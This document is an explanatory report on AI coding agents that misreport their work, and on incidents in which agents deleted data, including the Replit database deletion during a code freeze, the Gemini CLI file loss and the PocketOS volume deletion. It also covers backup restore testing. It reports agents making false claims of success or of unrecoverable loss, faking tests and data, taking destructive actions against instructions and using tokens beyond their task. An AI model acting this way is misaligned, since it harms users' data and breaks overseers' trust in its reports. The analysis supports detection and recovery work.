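The minutes count only the time the agent spent writing and running tools, so they leave out the developer's reading and testing. But they include work that somebody would have had to do anyway, such as pushing the changes to the right place. There is also no comparison group to show how long the same jobs would have taken if the agent had admitted the gap at first, so we can't tell how much of the work after a challenged report was caused by the false claim.

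A false report can also spread into a project's files. One agent created 4 to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong number was also in the project's status file, so the agent had to correct both the file and its message. If nobody had noticed, the next agent or developer to read the status file would have started from a false total, and restoring only the to-do files would not have fixed it.

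Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often, in 40.28% of messages about these problems compared with 17.90% of messages in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report, the record of the session up to that point, and guidance based on the kinds of error in the table above. It picks out the report's claims, compares each with the record and gives its evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

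| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims. Each score combines the share of a method's judgments that are right with the share of cases that it finds. In one session, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simple request did not.

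Both methods look much better than the judges Advani tested, but those judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, while these methods check one claim at a time. The 93.06% may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers who built the detector also wrote the labels it had to match, and they acknowledge that the detector and labels may share errors.

A detector of this kind depends on what the log contains. If the shop's agent wrote "I have reverted all my changes", the log would show three refunds and no later charges, so the detector should flag the claim. But if the agent had charged the three customers again and the payment tool had accepted the requests, the log would support a report that the $120 was back, even if a bank refused one of the charges the next day.

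### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish measurements of false reports, but these mostly compare one model with another and don't show how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents what work it has completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. To get this figure, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in real past conversations and labeled the results automatically.

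OpenAI lists overclaiming success as a usually low-severity form of misbehavior by coding agents. Its published comparison of coding sessions focuses on more serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, so it gives no separate rate for overclaiming. The low rating makes sense for a report that a developer will test anyway. It makes less sense after an incident, because an owner who believes the refunds have been reversed has no reason to check the ledger.

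OpenAI also describes a more serious case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, "even though it knew it had not". This is stronger evidence of knowing misreporting than the benchmarks provide, but it comes from an automated monitor's summary based on the model's written reasoning, which can mislead. Reading only the reasoning can also miss false reports. In some tests with broken tools, the model planned in its reasoning to disclose the failure, and the false report became clear only in the final reply.

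OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its coding work roughly four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These included false reports of completed actions and of verification. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally use to discourage it. The ratio is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra misreports less on those tasks, but it doesn't show how often either model misreports in ordinary use.

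Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a helper agent wrongly reports that it restored a file, the main agent may repeat the claim as fact, and the user would not know that it was never checked.

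Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would be a large improvement, but it doesn't extend to every kind of report. In file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 still often falsely claimed that its reviews were complete.

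### Claims of reverting or restoring

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues count claims of reverting or restoring separately, and the OpenAI and Anthropic figures above don't isolate them either. Session logs may contain fewer such claims than expected. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers often find it easier to click an undo button than to describe a rollback in a message, and clicking the button produces no agent report to check.

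The errors in these sessions still show how such a claim could be wrong. "I reverted my changes" implies that the agent undid all of them, and claims of completeness were the largest group of admitted errors. It also implies that the earlier version is now in use. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested an older version, and the old process was still running. Similarly, an agent could restore a faulty service's earlier files and report a successful rollback while the faulty version was still running.

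In the case closest to a restore, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table's keys already had a certain form, the code stopped before the step that restored missing indexes. The tests had not covered that condition.

These findings don't show how often agents falsely claim to have reverted changes. The 37.24% applies to whole reports, and the figure of about one in five claims covers every kind of coding work. Claims about restored files might be more reliable, since an agent can compare a file with its saved copy in seconds. Claims about refunds or emails could easily be less reliable, because the evidence is in someone else's system.

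Yang and colleagues recommend that a report give the evidence for each claim, the conditions under which the agent checked it, and what remains unverified. After the restore, the shop's agent could have written: "The 6 edited files match their saved copies. The 2 deleted files and the database column are still missing. I have not reversed the 3 refunds or corrected the 12 emails."

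## The 2025 Replit incident

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent told Jason Lemkin that his deleted database could not be recovered, but he then recovered it. Replit's website lets people build and publish apps by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from his posts on X and the screenshots in them. The Stack pointed out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and that "production" was a grand word for a project he had built in a few days.

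### The case day by day

Lemkin counted his days using Replit, and July 13 was Day 4, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He was enthusiastic at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on Day 7 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

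His mood changed on Day 8, July 17. He wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and misreporting a unit test, an automatic check of one piece of code. He had also declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change without his approval. A file in the project read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database.

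On July 18, Day 9, Lemkin posted that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, and that the agent had then deleted the live production database. He asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without asking and had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In many projects, a command with this name changes the database's tables to match the definitions in the code, which can delete whatever the code no longer defines.

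The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote.

He went back to building the app, and on July 20 he complained that users had no way to enforce a code freeze. Seconds later, he said, the agent broke the freeze again. The same day Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised several fixes, a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported.

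Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* places the deletion on Day 8 and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places it on Day 9, probably because it happened on Day 8 and Lemkin described it on Day 9. The agent deleted the company's database, although several reports say it deleted the codebase.

It is less clear who restored the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it "manually". Fast Company, in a passage quoted by *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit, and SFist reported that Replit had confirmed a restore from backup. All three accounts could be describing Lemkin using a Replit feature that restores data from copies Replit keeps, but none gives enough detail to be sure.

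### A false claim that recovery was impossible

Replit's public documentation contradicted the agent. According to the quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted that week, a rollback discards everything after a checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context", and "affects your entire development environment". This applied even to what Lemkin called a production database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explains that Replit apps used the same database for testing and for live data, which Lemkin's team had not realized.

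The feature was also two months old. In May 2025, Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, described how it worked. Neon keeps the history of changes to a database, typically for up to 7 days. To restore an earlier state, Replit requests a branch, which is a working copy of the database from a chosen moment, and replaces the current database with it. Emptying the tables changes the current data but not this history. So the agent could have been wrong about destroying all versions even if it had deleted every live record.

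Masad made the opposite claim on July 20, saying that Replit had backups and "a one-click restore for your entire project state". Lemkin's successful restore supports this for the database, but one restore can't establish that the feature recovers the "entire project state". The claim also leaves out anything the project had already done outside Replit.

Unlike the false successes that Advani counted, the agent's statement made things look worse than they were. A false claim that recovery is impossible can lead people to give up on data that still exists or rebuild it by hand. The copies also expire, so if Lemkin had believed the agent and asked Replit about the data two weeks later, recovery might have been impossible by then. SaaStr says the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

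In both kinds of error, the agent makes a claim about recovery without checking it. Here an easy check was available, because Replit (2025) had announced previews in May that let users look at an earlier version of an app without restoring it. Neon explained that a preview runs on a separate branch of the database. Opening a preview would have shown whether the executives' records were still there, at no risk to the current app.

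Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That explains why it didn't know the answer, but it could have said it didn't know and suggested trying a rollback or contacting the company. The Stack partly blamed Lemkin for trusting a language model instead of reading the manual. That is fair advice for professional programmers, but it is harsher on the people Replit was courting. The Register noted that the company promoted its tools with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills", and such a customer would naturally expect Replit's own agent to know what Replit can do.

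Some journalists repeated the claim too. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the operation and cited the agent's messages as confirmation.

### What the rollback could not settle

By Lemkin's account, the rollback restored the database. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but gives no count of the records afterward. The figures of 1,206 and 1,196 came from the agent's message, so they aren't independent totals to check the restored tables against. Replit's guide also warned that a rollback discards later edits, and Lemkin's team had rewritten the core pages on the day of the deletion. The rollback may have discarded some of that work, depending on which checkpoint Lemkin chose, but the published accounts don't identify the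 checkpoint.

Rollback can't separate true records from false ones. Lemkin said in a video that the agent had created a 4,000-record database full of fictional people. SFist presented the fabricated data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, and SaaStr also says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. But Lemkin complained about fake data on Day 8, in a post that The Register places before the deletion. If the agent invented the people before the checkpoint, restoring the checkpoint would bring back their records along with those of the real executives. Someone would then have to review the records and decide which to keep.

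The same goes for the false test results. A restored app still has the bugs it had at the checkpoint, and the agent had told Lemkin that some tests passed when they hadn't. Gizmodo reported that the agent had also built a fake algorithm to make the app appear to work. To find out the app's actual state, Lemkin would have needed to run the tests himself or have someone other than the agent run them.

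He also lost time, which a refund from Replit would not cover. SaaStr puts the whole experiment at more than 100 hours, but no report gives the number spent on the deletion and recovery.

### The agent's confession

Newspapers quoted the agent's apology widely, partly because it read like a guilty employee's. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and "destroyed months of work in seconds." When asked to rate the severity of its conduct, it answered 95 out of 100. These messages are poor evidence of what went wrong or how much damage there was.

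Lemkin's question already contained the main allegations, so the agent had only to agree. Language models often go along with the assumptions in a question, and a long apology is a likely continuation of an angry conversation. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, said that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". An agent's transcript normally includes the commands it ran, so the agent's statement about `npm run db:push` could still be an accurate reading of its own log, but such a log doesn't record panic.

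Some details of the confession don't hold up. The project was days old, so "months of work" is doubtful unless the agent meant the effort of collecting the contacts. The agent was also wrong about the database's versions, which mattered most to Lemkin. Its explanation of the cause is puzzling too, because it said that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty and had then run the command that destroyed the data. If the queries were returning nothing, either the records had gone before the command ran or the queries were failing for some other reason. Masad confirmed that an agent had deleted the data, but his promise of a postmortem suggests that Replit had not yet established how.

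The score of 95 isn't based on a defined scale. According to The Register, Lemkin asked for it before he discovered that the rollback worked, when he and the agent were both treating the data as lost. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that the agent justified the score as "an extreme violation of trust and professional standards". That justification concerns the agent's disobedience, which would have been just as serious if the command had deleted nothing. A reviewer would need to count the missing records to know the size of the loss.

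Lemkin came to a similar view. He told Fortune that, with what he had learned by then, he would have challenged the agent's report that it had deleted the database and found out that the report was wrong.

Much of the rest of the account still depends on his word. He and SaaStr are the source for the claim that he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. In The Register, the remark follows his complaint about the fictional people, while SaaStr applies it to unauthorized changes during the code freeze. Masad's statement independently supports the deletion, the shared database and the missing documentation, but not the fake records or the false test reports.

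### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced the separation of development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the change as a beta release for new apps, in which developers had to move changes into production themselves. SaaStr said Replit would also move existing apps automatically. On August 1, Replit gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit added rollback suggestions a week later, according to its *August 8, 2025* (2025).

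Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it was a true code freeze.

Separating the development and production databases makes it much harder for an agent to repeat the July deletion. It also means that a checkpoint now covers only the development database, so the rollback button that restored Lemkin's data would not restore lost production data today.

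| | At the time of the incident | In Replit's 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | One, for testing and live data | One for development, one for production |
| Agent's access to live data | Could change it | Reads a read-only copy |
| Checkpoint rollback | Reverted files and the shared database | Reverts files and can revert the development database, never production |
| Recovering live data | The same rollback | A separate restore to a chosen moment, or a daily backup |

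Replit's *Development and production* describes the read-only copy, and Replit's *Data recovery* states that checkpoint rollback "never touches your production database". To recover live data, the user picks a date and time in the database tool and restores the database to that second. The default window is 7 days. Users can shorten it to 6 hours or turn the feature off, and customers on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days. The restore replaces the live data, and afterwards the user can go further back but not forward again, so choosing too early a time could permanently erase good records.

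So if an agent today told a user that rollback can't restore a production database, it would be right about checkpoints, but it would be wrong to add that the data was gone, because the other restore feature might still work. Users and agents both need to know which of the two features a claim refers to.

Replit's pages are inconsistent about whether a rollback restores the database. The June 2026 version of *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* opens with a promise that users will "never have to worry about" losing their work, but says further down that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it under additional options. *Data recovery*, which is more recent, says the development database is restored together with the code. *Version control* still offered a return to any earlier state "with a single click, including database and AI context restoration". A user who read only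 that page could expect a rollback to restore far more than it now does.

*Checkpoints and Rollbacks* usefully ends its instructions by telling users to check that their files, database and agent context match the checkpoint. But as Waghmare and Sufi's database tests showed, a match would not show whether the rollback had erased someone's later work.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

A few days after Lemkin's posts, a user of Google's Gemini CLI lost files because the agent misread its own results. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, described the loss in a GitHub post that has since been deleted, so the details now come from other people's accounts. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to July 21.

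Gupta had asked the agent to move the files in his project into a new folder. Vanlightly retraced the steps in *Remediation*. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one at a time. Each file apparently took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before it, which would explain why only one survived. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty, and reported that this stage was complete. A successful move would also have emptied that folder, but listing the destination would have revealed the failure.

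When Gupta asked for the files back, the agent tried to reverse the moves and couldn't. It wrote that it had shown "gross incompetence" and had sent the files "to an unknown location", and it called the result an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". If the incident record is right that the files were overwritten, they were not in an unknown location, but the agent was probably correct that it couldn't get them back.

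Replit's agent had used much the same language about a database that Lemkin then restored, so an agent's apologetic tone doesn't help in deciding whether to keep looking. Vanlightly doubts that an agent that has lost track of the files' actual state should attempt the repair, since it could do more damage. He recommends recovery systems that work independently of the agent, with people carrying out some of the steps.

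## Backups and restores that had not been tested

Lemkin got his database back from a copy that neither he nor the agent had tried to use before. A *backup* is a copy of data, often of a whole database or disk, kept in case the original is lost. It usually covers more than an agent's checkpoint, including other people's work, but it may be a day old or more. A *restore test* means restoring a backup to a separate place and checking that the result is complete and usable. Until somebody has done that, a team that says it can recover because "we have backups" knows only that a backup job runs every night.

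### How a backup can exist and still fail

The best-documented failure predates coding agents. GitLab, which hosts software projects, described it in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). An engineer rebuilding a standby copy of the company's main database had already emptied the copy when he mistakenly deleted the data on the live server too. When the staff turned to their backups, they found that most of them were useless.

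GitLab was supposed to export its database to Amazon storage every day, but the storage folder was empty. The export program was an older version than the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent emails about the failures, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. GitLab also took disk snapshots of its file servers, but not of its database servers, because the team assumed the other backups were enough.

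An engineer had happened to take a snapshot of the database about six hours before the accident, to load recent data into a test system. Copying it back from the test system's slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab lost roughly six hours of database changes, which it estimated had affected up to 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived. GitLab said nobody had tested the backups because nobody had been responsible for doing so.

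An intact backup can also be deleted along with the original. Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code manage his websites' servers with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole setup with one command. The agent destroyed the setup, including a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Copies in several locations don't protect against this if one command or account controls them all. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, even though the fund kept copies in more than one region. The fund recovered because it also had a backup with another company, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) recounts.

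Grigorev got his records back in about a day with help from Amazon's support staff. Many customers never learn that their provider has a copy they can't see, and a customer can't test such a copy or decide how quickly to restore it. The provider may not have full control either. On May 20, 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, which hosts apps and databases for other businesses, and took Railway offline.

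Finally, a backup can be too old, or the good copies can expire before anyone notices the damage. In February 2026, Railway kept daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days. If an agent had emptied a rarely used table and nobody had noticed for four months, every remaining scheduled backup would have contained the empty table.

### A restore test, step by step

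Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for customers who use the PostgreSQL database, begins, "A backup you have never restored is unverified." It describes a short test in which the customer exports the live database to a file, creates an empty practice database, and loads the file into it with a setting that stops at the first error. The customer then compares each table's row count with the live database, checks some recent rows in the most important tables, and records how long the restore took and how old the file was.

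Suppose the shop's owner starts this test at 9:00 on a Wednesday. Her platform is supposed to copy the order database every night at 3:00.

She first checks the age of the data. The newest file dates from 3:00 on Tuesday because Wednesday's job failed. If she lost the database now, she would lose 30 hours of work, although she had assumed she could lose at most 24.

Next she loads the file and checks that it is complete. Even a complete backup will have fewer rows than the live database, so she has to count the rows people added after 3:00 on Tuesday and see whether they explain the gap.

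| Table | Live database | Restored copy | Added since the backup | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 5,260 | 5,200 | 60 | 0 |
| Customers | 3,130 | 3,110 | 20 | 0 |
| Returned goods | 410 | 0 | 5 | 405 |

The backup contains no returns data. The nightly job copies a fixed list of tables, and a colleague added the returns table after the list was written. The load finished without an error because the file contained every table on the list.

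Then she checks that the data is usable. She takes a spare copy of the shop's software, switches off its connections to the payment company and the mail provider, and connects it to the restored database. If the mail connection were on, the software might find Tuesday's emails still marked as unsent and send them again. She opens a recent order, searches for a customer and places a test order.

She spent 20 minutes finding the file and its password, 45 minutes loading it and 35 minutes checking, or 1 hour 40 minutes in all. The shop would then need another 5 hours to re-enter 60 orders from payment records and confirmation emails, at 5 minutes each, so a realistic estimate for recovery is 6 hours 40 minutes. The 405 older returns would still be missing.

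Three details of Railway's procedure could give an owner false confidence. Its query reads PostgreSQL's estimate of the rows in each table, so an owner should count the important tables exactly. The practice database is on the same server as the live one, so the test shows that the backup file loads, but not that anyone could use it if the server were gone. The comparison also assumes that the live database is correct. If an agent emptied a table before the backup, the live and restored tables will both have 0 rows and appear to match. Comparing order totals with the payment company's ledger would catch this, because changes to the shop's database don't affect the ledger.

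### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login detail didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, using an access token from a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

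The volume held both the live database and Railway's backups of it. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. One request, which took 9 seconds by Crane's account, removed the database and the backups from his view. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old, and he restored it. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from Stripe, the payment company, and from calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. He expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

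An ordinary restore test might not have prevented any of this. If Crane had loaded one of Railway's backups into a practice database the week before, it would probably have worked. The problem was where the backups were stored, which a test would reveal only if it assumed the volume no longer existed. Someone running that test would have looked for a copy elsewhere and found the three-month-old one.

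### What Railway recovered, and when

Published accounts disagree about whether PocketOS recovered its data. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. That was Crane's position on Saturday, when Railway had still not told him, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether recovery was possible. He later wrote on X that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had messaged him and that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post and dates it Monday, April 27. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Time zones may explain the difference.

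On Tuesday, April 28, Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the customer was "back up with all their data" (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Since the founder and Railway agree that Railway restored the data, Techzine's statement probably describes the first two days.

Both men also said, in comments to ABC or in posts it quoted, that the restore took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper contacted Crane. PocketOS's customers went without their recent data from Friday afternoon until at least Sunday, although Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within 10 minutes of the deletion. The 30 minutes measure how fast Railway could restore a volume once someone with the right access took up the case, so a customer in Crane's position should plan for something closer to two days.

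"All their data" is Railway's description, and it is less certain. Crane confirmed the recovery, but neither published a count of the restored bookings. Even a perfect copy would end on Friday afternoon. Over the weekend, the rental companies had been working in the three-month-old database and re-entering bookings by hand, so when the newer data returned, somebody had to combine the two without losing that work or duplicating reservations. None of the accounts describes how PocketOS did this.

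It is also unclear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. He also wrote that the deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the interface, which could mean that they still existed. Cooper mentioned both kinds in his statement to ABC. So Crane's statement that the agent had deleted every volume-level backup may have been wrong, like the Replit agent's statement about Lemkin's database. But Crane had more reason for it, because the backups had disappeared from his screen and the documentation gave the same explanation.

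PocketOS could not find, test or restore the offsite copy itself, and other customers cannot assume that Railway will do so for them. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a live database asked Railway to run the check that had saved PocketOS. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

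After the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of May 1, announced that deletions through the API would take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through the website already did. Until then, according to the notice, the API had removed volumes immediately and with "no recovery path". Customers had no way to recover a volume, but Railway itself had found one a few days earlier. A 48-hour delay would have helped PocketOS because its customers noticed the deletion at once. An owner whose agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon, and who first looks on Monday, would be too late to undo it.

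In its PostgreSQL guide, Railway tells customers to plan as though its disaster backups didn't exist. It says that wiping a volume deletes the volume's backups, and that only exports stored outside the project survive if somebody deletes the project or the volume. Customers have to create those exports themselves. The guide includes a script that makes one each night and sends it to separate storage, but the first storage option it suggests is a bucket at Railway. The PocketOS agent had a token that opened the whole account, so it might have been able to reach a bucket in that account as easily as it reached the volume.

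### Backups of an empty database

Another Railway customer, who ran a website for dental practices, was told for weeks that his backups were safe when they were empty. He found his live database empty too, and in the June 2026 support thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, he asked Railway, under the username mycal2, to restore either of two locked backups from April, each about 1.1 GB. Whenever he tried to restore one himself, Railway created a new volume that never connected to the database, then deleted it after about 20 minutes. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.

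Railway staff confirmed a fault in the restore function. On June 20, they told the user that his data was safe and both backups were "fully intact". Five days later, they told him that every backup held an empty database because the rows had been deleted before the oldest one was made, so even a working restore function could not have recovered his data.

The staff's mistake was understandable because the backups existed, were locked against deletion, and, at 1.1 GB, seemed to contain data. But deleted rows can still take up disk space, so a backup's size doesn't show how much data a user could read from it. Railway gave its first two answers without opening a backup and counting the rows, which would have taken minutes and produced the true answer weeks earlier.

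Railway's engineers then rebuilt records from the deleted data still on the disk. They recovered the records of nine dental practices, including reviews and bookings, but not some photo galleries and opening hours. They described this as "the complete recoverable set", which a hurried reader could take to mean the complete data. Railway's software had also marked the thread as solved earlier, while the database was still empty, because nobody had posted for a while.

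The customer complained that Railway's backups had been his only option. He could have made his own exports, but any made after the deletion would have been just as empty. A monthly restore test that counted the practices would have revealed the loss while an older, good copy might still have existed.

### The July and October 2026 reports

In July 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of his web project within ten minutes. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* on the Russian site SecurityLab, the agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt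 the structure from outdated files that did not include them.

The agent promptly told the developer that it had destroyed the database and that it was at fault. Its account of the damage appears to have been accurate.

The backups returned only part of the data. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* reports, citing the developer's later comments, that he restored 96 pages with the help of a different AI model and that 21 pages had no backup. He could regenerate those 21 in a few minutes because a program had originally written them. Antipov adds that some data survived in other sources, and that the developer had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database.

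The recovery may have been incomplete. The lost data also included users, reviews and likes, which no program could regenerate, and neither report explains what happened to them. The project was a testing ground with almost no users, so the loss may have been tiny, but at a busier site the same backups could have restored every page without any customer records. Both reports rest on one anonymous person's posts, which neither Anthropic nor the database's host has confirmed.

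There is stronger evidence of a backup failure in the October case than of a mistake by an agent. The Swedish channel TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge*, a competition show, from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* notes that TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

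TV4's explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel at first knew nothing about an agent. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup hadn't worked. TV4 later cited its investigation in blaming "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4, which commissioned the show, has a reason to play down an embarrassing cause. Both accounts could be partly true if a person mistakenly gave an agent too much access.

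No account explains how the backup failed. It might never have run, it might have left out the edit, or whoever erased the season might have erased the backup too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so Mastiff can make the season again. But it lost the selecting and cutting, which Aftonbladet's source put at several hundred days. In a restore test, an editor would have opened the restored project and tried to play an episode, which would have made any of the three faults obvious.

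### How often restores fail, and what official guidance requires

Like the complaints on Cursor's forum, these cases can't show how often restores fail. Most of the percentages cited come from companies that sell backup products, and they depend on whether a slow restore counts as a failure. Vendor surveys can also miss the most worrying group, managers who have never tried a restore and so have no failures to report.

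The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two backup tests in its catalogue of safeguards for federal agencies, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The first checks backups for reliability and integrity, at an interval that each organization chooses. The second uses a sample of the backed-up data to restore selected functions, which is closer to the test at the shop. NIST's companion list of minimum safeguards includes the first test for systems of moderate or high importance, and the second only for systems of high importance. A federal agency could therefore meet the minimum for many of its systems without ever restoring a working function.

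NIST's voluntary *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024) also calls for checking a backup's integrity before restoring from it, then checking the restored systems and confirming that they operate normally. In the dental case, the first check would have shown that the backups were empty before anyone promised that the data was safe.

The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, advises organizations to keep backups offline and to test them regularly "in a disaster recovery scenario". The advice guards against criminals who look for backups and delete them before demanding money. It applies equally to agents, because an agent with a powerful token can delete anything the token gives it access to, even if it intends no harm. If Crane had followed this advice, he would have had a recent copy that no request to Railway could delete, and he would have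 known how long it took to restore.

None of these documents sets a fixed testing interval for everyone. Testing on a schedule isn't enough, because some backups stop working when something else changes. GitLab's exports failed because the database was newer than the export program, and the shop's missed the returns because of a new table. An owner should repeat the test about once a month and after every upgrade or change to the database's structure. An agent can make such changes several times a day, so the shop's nightly job would need to count its own rows and alert the owner when a table is missing. GitLab decided to automate its restore tests and put somebody in charge of them.

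## What a post-incident review should list before it says "recovered"

A restore test shows whether a copy is usable. After a real incident, someone also has to decide whether the damage is repaired and record that decision, usually in a written review called a postmortem. Common postmortem templates cover causes, timelines and lessons, but a reviewer can complete one without stating which consequences remain.

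A *residual-effect inventory* is a list of every effect of an incident, its current state and how someone checked that state, included in the post-incident review. The proposed design below combines parts of existing forms with fields based on the Replit and PocketOS incidents.

### What existing forms cover

Before writing "recovered", a reviewer needs to know which effects remain, what evidence there is that the repairs worked, and what nobody has checked. Current review forms cover some of these better than others.

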